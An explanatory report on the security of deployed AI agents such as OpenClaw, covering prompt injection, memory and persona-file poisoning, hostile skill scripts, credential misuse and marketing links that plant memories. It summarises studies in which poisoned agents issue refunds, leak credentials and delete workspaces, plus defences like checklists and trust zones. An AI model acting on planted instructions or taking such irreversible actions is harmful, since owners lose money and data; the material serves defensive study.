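# Security of AI agents after release: memory, third-party extensions, identity and monitoring

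## What a deployed agent adds to its model

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act, such as by sending an email, editing a file or running a command. The trained model by itself, called the base model, only takes in text and puts out text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools that the model's output calls for, stores memory between conversations and enforces any permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

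A released version of a base model mostly stays the same, but the agent built around it keeps changing. Its owner installs third-party extensions, its memory fills up, it gains credentials for more accounts, and it reads text written by strangers every day. As a result, two agents that started with the same model may behave quite differently a month later, and an attacker with no access to the model can often reach one of the other parts.

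### One session, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small design studio has an assistant of this kind. It reads the studio's email and keeps a memory file of notes, such as which printer the studio uses and when the rent is due. It has one skill, an extension made of written instructions, which the owner installed from a marketplace (a public catalogue of extensions) to handle invoices. It also holds a payment service's token, a long secret string that lets anyone who presents it spend the studio's money. On Monday morning the owner types, "Pay last week's invoices."

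That message opens a session, a series of messages and actions that share one transcript. Pirch and colleagues reduce a session to a short algorithm, which the studio's assistant would carry out roughly like this.

The harness spends most of its time waiting for a message to arrive or a timer to go off. When the owner's message arrives, a component called the gateway checks that the sender is someone the assistant may talk to. The harness then loads the text that sets out the assistant's role and rules, the relevant parts of memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It joins these into one long text (the system prompt) and sends it to the model with the owner's request. Some harnesses leave out part of this material at first. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, initially includes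 only each skill's name, description and file location, and the model gets the full instructions when it opens the file.

The model's output is either a reply to the owner or a request for a tool. Here it would probably request a search of the inbox. The harness runs the search, adds the emails to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model. The model's next output opens the invoice skill, and the one after that requests a payment, giving the amount and the account. The harness attaches the token and the payment goes through. The loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches its limit on steps. The owner then gets a message listing three payments.

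The harness may also have written a note to the memory file along the way, for example that the printer has a new bank account. That note will load in later sessions whether or not it is true. Pirch and colleagues single out the step where a harness condenses a long conversation into memory, because mistakes and planted text can enter permanent storage at that point.

A base model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Whatever the assistant "remembers" about the studio is text that the harness supplied for the current call. That text mixes the owner's request, the skill's instructions and the strangers' emails. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted material in a single context.

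### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, under the name Warelay. After several more names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It is free, runs on the user's own machine and works with a base model of the user's choosing. The user talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. In February, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

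OpenClaw spread very fast. By May 2026, Pirch and colleagues report, more than 360,000 people had starred it on the code-hosting site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there. They also count over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical. Xataka's one-year retrospective, *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, reports that 42,000 installations were at one point exposed on the open internet. It adds that firms including Nvidia and Google followed with their own agents, while Xiaomi and LG built theirs directly on OpenClaw. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, changed memory, skills, plugins and security together, as InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) notes, so results from the spring do not necessarily hold for the autumn.

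OpenClaw is convenient for research because nearly everything about an agent is stored in plain text files that anyone can open. According to *Agent workspace*, a page of the project's documentation, `AGENTS.md` holds the operating rules, `SOUL.md` the persona, tone and boundaries, `IDENTITY.md` the agent's name, and `USER.md` the owner's preferences and relationships. OpenClaw's packaged documentation adds that the harness copies files of this kind into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session. Long-term memory goes in `MEMORY.md`, which should load only in the owner's private session, not in group chats. The workspace also has a dated notes file for each day and a folder for skills. Copying the workspace to a new machine restores what OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* calls the assistant's "mind". The same page warns that the workspace is only a default location and that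 the agent can work on files outside it.

OpenClaw belongs to a wider class. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, call its members open agentic systems and give them five defining properties:

1. A language model acts as planner. It interprets what the user wants and generates a series of actions at runtime.
2. External tools or skills can do things with side effects, such as changing files, running commands or calling other services.
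3. A memory layer stores information and retrieves it in later uses.
4. Actions run with real privileges, on the user's machine, in the cloud or both.
5. Outside developers can contribute tools that run within the system's domain of trust.

The studio's assistant has all five, and according to Chen and colleagues, so do coding agents such as Claude Code. Pirch and colleagues exclude coding agents from their study because, they say, the makers of these agents control the surroundings more tightly. The two papers' findings therefore cover slightly different sets of agents.

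### Persona files and credentials

The word "identity" has two meanings in this field, and they have very little to do with each other.

Pirch and colleagues use "identity" to mean an agent's name, manner and preferences. A new OpenClaw-style agent collects these from its owner in a round of setup questions known as "hatching". The answers go into text files like `SOUL.md`, for which "persona files" is a clearer name. Security engineers usually use "identity" to mean an agent credential, which is the key, token or certificate an agent uses to prove to another system what it is and what it may do.

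Suppose the studio's persona file contains the rule "Never pay more than €500 without asking." The payment service receives only the token, not the rule, so if the token is good for €50,000, that is the actual limit. The €500 rule is text in the model's input, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the same input can override such rules. Somebody who rewrites the persona file gains no new access but changes how the agent uses the access it already has, while somebody who copies the token can spend the money without using the agent at all.

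OpenClaw stores persona files in the workspace and tokens and logins in a separate hidden directory, which its *Secrets, storage, and logs* describes file by file. However, according to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent can use its ordinary file or shell tools to open any file it can read that contains a plain-text credential.

### Who can change what, and when

For the studio's assistant, the possibilities look like this.

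| Part | Who can change it after release | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The company that trained it; the owner, by switching models | At the next call to the model |
| Persona files | The owner; the agent, using its file tools; any program that can write to the folder | Usually at the next session |
| Memory file | The owner; the agent as it works; indirectly, anyone whose text the agent saves | At the next session that loads it |
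| Invoice skill | Its publisher, through an update; the owner; the agent | When the model next opens the changed file |
| Payment token | The payment service and the owner, who can limit or revoke it | At once |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | When the agent reads it |

The model's developer controls only the top row, and even there the owner can switch to another developer's model. The agent itself appears in three rows, partly by design. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains, for example, that in Hermes, a rival harness, the agent maintains the file about its user.

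The parts also differ in how long a successful attack lasts. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), rates a hostile prompt as lasting for the session. The effect of tampered memory lasts as long as the memory is kept, and that of an over-broad token as long as the token is valid. With a compromised extension, the attacker keeps control through the update channel. An attack by email can outlast the session if the agent writes something from the email into memory.

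### Prompt injection

An email should only be material for the assistant to work on. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model treats as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview, and the system does. The studio's equivalent would be an invoice containing an instruction to the assistant.

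Engineers have solved this kind of problem before. Telephone networks used to carry control signals on the same channel as voices, and callers could interfere by whistling. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Databases have a similar fix. A programmer can send the command and the user's data separately, so nothing in the data can run as a command.

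A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and computes a likely next token from all of it. Developers add role tags to mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give those tags weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in each tag and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal state which tag was in force. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to text that sounded like a user talking. In one model, the probe rated this text 99.7 percent "user" under a user tag and 87.6 percent "user" under a tool tag, which is the tag an email would have, so the rating depended mostly on the wording. Attacks also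 succeeded more often when the probe found more of this confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe found the least confusion to 70 percent where it found the most.

How often injection works depends a great deal on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, which closely resembles the studio's assistant, the user asks for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message gets the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at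 rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not real-world frequencies, because contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, which outsiders seldom do. Still, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker need not devise a new one each time.

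The best models have improved since. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, and that on Gray Swan's general test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for the previous Opus. That is a large gain, but only for one model. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes many small and older models, found 19.6 percent of attack runs compromised on average, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 41.9 percent. An OpenClaw owner can use any of these models. The labs don't seem to consider the problem solved either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeat contests through August 2026 and a three-week bug bounty aimed at harnesses already in production.

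David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed the way SQL injection was, and would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that people can manipulate into using privileges they don't have themselves. This leads to a design rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. A stranger cannot spend the studio's money, so the assistant should not be able to spend it while reading a stranger's email. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from paying emailed invoices unless a person approves each payment.

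### Controls on the model and controls on the agent

Base-model governance means controlling the model itself by training it to refuse some requests and resist injected ones, testing it before release, and restricting who gets it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's pre-release evaluations of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

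Post-release controls cover a deployed agent's memory, extensions, credentials and permissions, and whether anyone has registered the agent or monitors it. Many are settings in the harness. By default, most of OpenClaw's chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignore the message, and a built-in audit command checks an installation for risky settings, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. The project assumes one trusted operator per installation and advises people who don't trust each other not to share one. Sandboxing, which runs tools in a closed-off environment, is off by default. Commercial products may decide more of this for the user. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an assistant much like the studio's, requires approval before it sends a message or makes a payment, and will not move money between accounts even with approval, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches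 Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. Outside the harness, a marketplace can screen the skills it lists, a payment service can issue a token with a low limit, and a company can keep a register of which agents exist, who owns them and what they can reach.

The two kinds partly overlap, since choosing a well-trained model is also a decision the owner makes after release. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* calls that choice the "first and cheapest layer", but still recommends hard limits on tools wherever the owner could not accept the damage. Researchers have so far studied attacks more than such limits. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found much work on breaking agents and measuring the failures, but much less on running agents safely, keeping stored memory intact, or revoking permissions.

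## A live assistant with altered memory, persona files and skills

An agent rereads its stored files across sessions, so text that an attacker plants in them can take effect in a later session. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such text can do. The researchers used a working OpenClaw installation on a Mac Mini, connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's own files. They controlled all the accounts and every address that received stolen data, and ran Stripe in test mode so that no money moved.

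The paper sorts what the agent stores into three kinds: knowledge, identity and capability. Knowledge is mainly the memory file. Identity is the persona files, including `AGENTS.md` and `USER.md`. Capability is the skills folder, which can hold written instructions and scripts (short programs).

### Planting in one session, harm in another

Nearly every attack took two sessions. In the first, the researchers planted a false or hostile item in the stored files. In the second, with the earlier conversation gone, they sent a harmless-sounding request that would lead the agent to use that item.

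In the refund demonstration on Wang and colleagues' project page, the agent was asked in a chat message to note that the owner regularly refunds recent charges. In a new session, it responded to a request for "the usual refund pass" by issuing six refunds worth $867.97. Without the planted note, the agent asked for confirmation. An attack on the persona files added a web address to the owner's profile as a backup location, and the agent later uploaded login credentials there. The skill attack used a tool for looking up the computer's internet address, which returned the right address but also deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background.

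In six of the 12 scenarios, the agent leaks private information: credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails or psychiatric notes. The other six involve actions that are hard to undo. The agent refunds charges, cancels subscriptions, deletes its workspace, permanently deletes emails, or sends an email in the owner's name that ends a contract or gives a stranger administrator rights over a cloud account.

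Each model went through 88 test cases. Twelve were baselines, one per scenario, with nothing planted. Of the other 76, 24 tampered with knowledge, 26 with persona files and 26 with skills. In half of the knowledge cases, the researchers planted a false statement earlier in the same conversation instead of in the memory file, so these cases took only one session. They ran every case five times and averaged the results.

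An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking. The researchers looked for outside evidence, such as an email arriving at the target address or a refund in Stripe's records. If the agent refused, asked a question or requested confirmation, they counted the attack as stopped. Some owners would have approved the action, so a few of the attacks counted as stopped could have succeeded in real use.

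The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Nothing planted | Memory | Persona files | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Average | 24.6 | 74.4 | 64.3 | 68.3 |

Tampering raised the rate for every model and every kind of file. The baselines are rough because each comes from only 60 runs, and GPT-5.4's has a standard deviation of almost 12 points. But even the smallest rise in the table was about 23 points, from 10.0 to 33.1 percent for Opus 4.6 with altered persona files, and the standard deviations there are only about 3 points.

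Wang and colleagues also measured the two stages separately. Three of the models accepted practically every change to the memory file, and Opus accepted 75 percent. The models accepted changes to persona files less often, from 65 percent for Opus to 96 percent for GPT-5.4. When the researchers put the false memories in the file themselves, harm followed in 80 to 100 percent of runs. Most models acted less often on false statements in the current conversation. Opus acted on 40 percent of these, half its rate for the memory file, but GPT-5.4's two rates were nearly the same.

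The attacker in this experiment starts from a strong position, because the false notes went in through the owner's own chat channel, as if the owner had asked for them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoRedClaw* that this makes the attack too easy, because an agent can hardly treat its user's request to edit a file as harmful. Some of the triggers are also unlikely to occur in normal use. An owner who has never done a refund pass is unlikely to ask for the usual one, so either the attacker must send that message too or the planted note must fit something the owner really does. The table therefore mostly shows what happens once hostile text is in the files. Getting it there without the owner's account, for example through links, emails or invitations, is a separate step with its own success rate.

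### Scripts that the model never reads

The skills column combines two very different kinds of attack. In 12 cases the hostile instruction was in the skill's written text, which the model reads, and in the other 14 it was in a script.

If the owner asks for the computer's internet address, the model outputs a request to run the skill's script. The harness passes the script to the operating system, which runs every line with the agent's permissions. Only what the script prints returns to the model's input, and here that is the address the owner wanted. OpenClaw doesn't require the model to read the script first, so the line that deletes the workspace may never appear in any text the model processes. In that case, training the model to refuse harmful instructions can't prevent the deletion.

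The success rates, again in percent, differ accordingly.

| Model | Hostile text in the skill | Hostile script in the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3 | 100.0 |

Opus almost never followed a hostile instruction that it read, but it ran every hostile script. GPT-5.4 did a little better on scripts because it sometimes opened one before running it and then refused. The two models have nearly the same overall score for skills, 55.4 and 57.7 percent, but their scores result from different behavior. The scores also depend on the mix of cases, and Opus would have looked much safer if the test had included more text and fewer scripts.

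### Three defences made of text

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest rates after tampering. Each gives the model extra text to read. The first adds safety facts to the memory file, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second adds rules to `AGENTS.md`, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. The third is a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with real consequences. The checks include whether the owner clearly requested the action, whether anyone could undo it, and whether soft wording such as "routine" understates it.

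| Defence (Sonnet 4.5) | Nothing planted | Memory | Persona files | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Rules in `AGENTS.md` | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| GuardianClaw | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

GuardianClaw did best in every column. Wang and colleagues think this is because it applies at the moment of action, while the added facts and rules are only more text next to the poisoned text. Another possible reason is that the checklist fits these particular attacks well. It warns against acting on stored habits and against phrases like "the usual", and the refund attack relies on both. Attacks its authors did not anticipate might get past it more often.

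With GuardianClaw in place, attacks through tampered skills still succeeded 63.8 percent of the time, mostly because so many of the cases used scripts. Scripts made up 14 of the 26 skill cases, so a checklist that stopped every hostile written instruction but no scripts would still leave a success rate of 54 percent.

The checklist also works only if it is loaded. When the researchers installed GuardianClaw but did not load it at the start of each session, the agent did not open it on its own, even before sensitive actions. The rates stayed at 71.7 percent for memory, 76.2 percent for persona files and 83.1 percent for skills.

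Wang and colleagues report only attack results for the three defences, so it is unknown how much the defences disrupt ordinary work. The disruption could be considerable, because a request for confirmation counts as a stopped attack. An agent that asked for confirmation of every action would get a perfect score, except on attacks that use scripts. For those, the researchers recommend controls outside the model. Code signing would let the harness check who published a script and whether anyone has changed it since. A sandbox would limit what the script can reach, and a rule could require a person's approval before any script runs.

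### Locking the files

Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the planting itself. They added an instruction to `AGENTS.md` that the agent show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it. The instruction covered memory and persona files but not skills. They then sent requests for the hostile changes from the main experiment and a matched set of requests for legitimate changes, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details.

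Averaged over the four models, the share of hostile changes written to the files fell from 87.0 to 5.0 percent, and the share of legitimate changes fell from 100 to about 6 percent, a cut of roughly 94 percent in both cases. With Sonnet 4.5, hostile changes got through slightly more often than legitimate ones, at 16.8 percent compared with 13.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between evolution and safety. An assistant is useful partly because it learns, for example, that the studio has changed printers or that the owner no longer takes calls on Fridays. It stores what it learns in the same files that an attacker wants to change, so blocking all changes to those files stops the attacker from altering them but also stops the assistant from learning.

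However, the low figures partly reflect obedience rather than poor judgement. The added paragraph told the agent not to write a change in the same message as the proposal, so an agent that obeyed perfectly would write nothing after the first message, whatever the request was. Wang and colleagues do not describe an owner who then replies "yes". With such an owner, most legitimate changes would presumably go through after one more message each.

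Whether approval would also stop attacks depends on who gives it. If the hostile text came from a web page, the approval request goes to the real owner, who can refuse. But an attacker writing in the owner's chat, as in this experiment, can approve the change.

### What a selective gate would need to know

It would be better to have a gate that blocks only bad changes, and one obvious design has another model judge each change. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, built such a gate for OpenClaw, mainly to catch risky habits that enter the files during ordinary conversation. It reviews the edits after each interaction and reverses those that look dangerous. The most careful version, in which three models vote, missed about 5 percent of risky edits but reversed 49 to 61 percent of harmless ones. The reviewing models were small or fairly old, so newer ones might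 do better. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the owner about suspicious edits instead of rejecting them.

False alarms also occur when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations. One, a filter that checked memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld 2.2 percent of those it checked. A blind audit of 50 withheld memories found no good reason for withholding 48 of them. However, the agent's answers did not get measurably worse.

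The wording of a note is a poor guide to whether to trust it because, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out, poisoned entries can look just like valid facts. Suppose the studio's printer changes banks and emails its new account number. A fraudster's email could be identical except for the number. Before the assistant could use the new number for a payment, a gate would need to check where it came from and whether that source is allowed to change payment details. It would also need to check what the assistant might later do with the note, and whether a source the attacker can't control confirms it.

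An agent can easily lose track of where a note in its memory came from. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that reads a web page and saves a summary in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own and contains no reference to the page. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a confident tone is enough to fool a gate that bases its trust in a note on the content. Capping a note's trust at the level of its source held up better in the same work. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that such schemes assume the record of origin is trustworthy, so an attacker who can forge that record can bypass them.

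OpenClaw has its own gate, but it uses a different signal. According to *Continual-ARC* (2026), a scheduled process called "dreaming" moves a note into `MEMORY.md` only after the agent's own searches have recalled it at least three times, with three different queries. This measures how useful the note is but doesn't check who wrote it. The process promoted no notes in the paper's tests, including shorter runs with memory search properly set up.

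*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a gate that works. The system will store almost anything, but claims from outside go into an untrusted zone, together with their source, and the parts of the agent that plan and act never read that zone. Only a component called the gatekeeper can move a claim into trusted memory, after checking it against the owner's fixed policy and what is already in trusted memory, neither of which the attacker can edit directly.

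Across four models, successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted all three harmless facts in each of 30 trials and never promoted a hostile instruction in another 30. Without the check against trusted material, hostile claims reached trusted memory in 21 of 30 trials for one type of attack and 25 of 30 for another. Ma and colleagues wrote attacks designed to get around the gatekeeper, and these failed in all 30 trials.

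These results are good, but they come from four memory scenarios, none of which involved a hostile script. The separation also relies on prompts and tool settings, and the operating system does not enforce it. Some legitimate changes would still need the owner's confirmation. If nothing in trusted memory confirmed the printer's new account number, the gatekeeper would presumably leave it in the untrusted zone until the owner did. Even so, *ZoneClaw* suggests that the trade-off is less fundamental than Wang and colleagues thought. It seems to come from giving everything in the files the same authority.

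### How much depends on the model

Wang and colleagues argue that the weakness is structural and not specific to any model, because all four models got worse under every kind of tampering. The results for scripts support this argument well, since even Opus 4.6 ran every hostile script.

The choice of model made a large difference to attacks that used text. With altered persona files, Opus carried out the harmful action in 33.1 percent of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 85.4 percent. With hostile text in a skill, the figures were 3.3 and 75.0 percent. Opus without any defence also had lower rates in every column of the results table than Sonnet with the extra rules in `AGENTS.md`. An owner would therefore have gained more by switching from Sonnet to Opus than by writing those rules, although neither would have made the assistant safe.

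The harness, the program around the model, also affects how often these attacks succeed. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both OpenClaw and Claude Code. Once an instruction from outside content had got into memory, it changed a later decision in 59 to 76 percent of cases. Swapping the harness moved that rate by 12.5 to 17 percentage points, while swapping the model moved it by about 1 to 3. Because the two models were similarly resistant, the comparison does not show how much a more resistant model would help. Li and colleagues found a larger difference between harnesses. With Sonnet 4.5, attempts to plant something succeeded in 62 percent of their cases in OpenClaw and 6 percent in SeClaw, a security-focused harness that also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

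### Other attacks and newer models

*Your Agent, Their Asset* relies on narrow evidence. Researchers experienced in attacking OpenClaw wrote all the attacks by hand and ran them on a single installation. Newer models have since superseded all four they tested. The researchers also tampered with only one kind of file at a time. They expect combined attacks to do more damage, which would make their figures a lower bound.

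Li and colleagues generated attacks automatically instead of writing them by hand. Their system plants hostile text only through outside content that the agent reads, such as web pages and documents. With OpenClaw running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20.1 percent of the generated planting attempts worked, far below the 87 percent of hostile changes that went through in the owner's own chat. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differed, but it suggests that much of the danger in the original experiment came from the attacker's access to that chat. When the hostile text was already in the files, 46.1 percent of the generated attacks worked. The 62 percent for Sonnet 4.5 comes from a benchmark built from the successful attempts, which raises the rates.

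*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tests somewhat newer models in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In early trials, the researchers did not easily get an agent to overwrite its own memory files by exposing it to outside content. They then planted hostile rules in the files directly and ran each test ten times. The results depended heavily on the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a rule to add code that prints the user's private key. But Opus installed a software package with known security holes in 9 of 10 trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in 8. GPT-5.5 always followed a rule to recommend a particular credit card, while Opus never did. *MemHarmBench* includes one test with a more recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5. A seller's image on a web page contained an instruction to favour a certain product in future. The agent did so in a later session in 40 percent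 of cases, compared with 2.5 percent when the image was clean.

A model may ignore a hostile rule without removing it. When Gadgil and colleagues ran ten sequences of several sessions each, Opus 4.7 refused every time to add the code that prints the private key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten. If the owner later switched to a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, that model would load the same file. Haiku 4.5 followed the rule in 8 of 10 single-session trials.

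## False memories planted through links, emails and invitations

Wang and colleagues planted their false notes in a laboratory, through the owner's chat. Companies now use links to try much the same thing on the public. Microsoft (2026) described the practice in February and named it "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

Planting a false memory usually starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page. The button links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. The link's address contains a prewritten request, which appears in the assistant's input box as if the visitor had typed it. The request asks for a summary, but it also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant has persistent memory and complies, the saved instruction can affect later conversations unrelated to that page.

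Suppose the owner of the design studio clicks such a button on the blog of a firm that sells accounting software. A month later, the owner asks the assistant which accounting software to buy, and the assistant ranks the firm's product first. The owner has no reason to connect the answer with the blog.

### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind in AI-related links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of the companies sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat a site as a good source on some topic, while the most aggressive were meant to store whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a ready-made code package, so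 a company can add such a button to its site about as easily as any other plugin.

All these figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether a saved note changed any later answer. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in Copilot. The harms it describes are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier. Because the count comes from links in emails, it probably misses buttons that people came across only on websites.

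So the report is good evidence that companies want to do this, and weak evidence about how well it works.

### Why ordinary marketing is part of the threat

Every case Microsoft found involved a real business rather than criminals or hackers, which means anyone with something to sell has a motive to plant memories. Companies have spent decades adjusting their web pages to rank higher in search engines, and the makers of tools for planting memories market them as the next version of that practice.

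Advertising is also hard for a model to refuse, because people do ask their assistants to remember a favourite supplier and a planted request looks the same. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, GPT-5.5 always followed the planted credit-card rule, which was advertising of this kind. Training a model to refuse dangerous actions doesn't help much when the action is a slightly biased recommendation.

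Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a whole site could also give extra weight to hostile comments posted there. A fraudster could also use the same kind of link to store something more harmful than praise, such as new bank details for the studio's printer.

### Where a note loses its origin

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing, and forgetting or rolling back. An agent might, for example, receive an email announcing the printer's new account number, and the printer may or may not have sent it.

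When the assistant reads the email, the harness adds it to the transcript marked as the output of a tool, so at this point the record still shows where the text came from. Then something has to trigger a write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* distinguishes four triggers:

- an explicit instruction to save something;
- a standing rule in the system prompt to save whatever seems useful;
- the condensing of a conversation that has grown too long or is ending;
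- in some harnesses, the agent's own decision to turn a finished task into a reusable skill.

The studio's assistant follows a standing rule and writes a note saying that the printer now uses a certain account. The note is in the model's own words and doesn't mention or link to the email it came from, so the origin is lost even if the email stays in the inbox for years.

OpenClaw would store the line in a text file. Other harnesses use a vector database, in which a separate model converts each note into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Either store could record a note's source, if the step that writes the note supplies it. A few systems instead train what they learn into the model's weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this makes a single record much harder to trace or delete.

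On Monday the owner types "Pay last week's invoices." The harness either loads the whole memory file or converts the request into a list of numbers and fetches the notes whose lists are closest to it. Closeness depends on topic, so a false note about the printer's account matches as well as a true one. The false note then enters the model's input alongside things the owner really said, and the payment goes to the account in that note. Any other agent that shares the memory also gets the note.

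Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often the source of a claim is lost when an agent writes the claim to memory. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came only from another source, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. They tested seven methods of writing memory on these conversations, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven models each. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims that the user had never endorsed were saved as if the user had endorsed them. In the remaining combination, the model saved none of those claims.

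On average, 17.8 percent of the unendorsed claims gained authority in this way. The figure is this low because the models didn't save 74 percent of the claims at all. About two thirds of the claims they did save were stored without their source. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, the share that gained authority rose to 55.8 percent. Adding an instruction to preserve the source reduced it to 9.9 percent.

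### Earlier attacks and what the vendors fixed

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could get ChatGPT to save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a question of model safety, not security. A month later, Rehberger demonstrated a memory that made ChatGPT send everything the user typed, in every later conversation, to an outside server. OpenAI's fix to its Mac app in September blocked only the route by which the data left. According to Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page could still write to memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later demonstration in which a shared file wrote to memory and again leaked data in every conversation that followed.

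Google's Gemini generally avoided using its memory tool while handling outside documents, but Rehberger got it to save false facts about the user from an uploaded document after the user kept chatting. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini did, though, show a notice with a link to the saved memories whenever it stored something.

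Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked about coming events, Gemini read instructions they had put in an invitation's title and then deleted appointments, opened the windows of a connected home or started a video call. These attacks took effect within a single conversation. The paper lists long-term memory poisoning among its threats but relies on Rehberger's demonstration for it, and rates the impact of disinformation planted that way as minor. However, an invitation stays in the calendar, so Gemini can read it again the next time the user asks. Google responded with more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that detect injected text.

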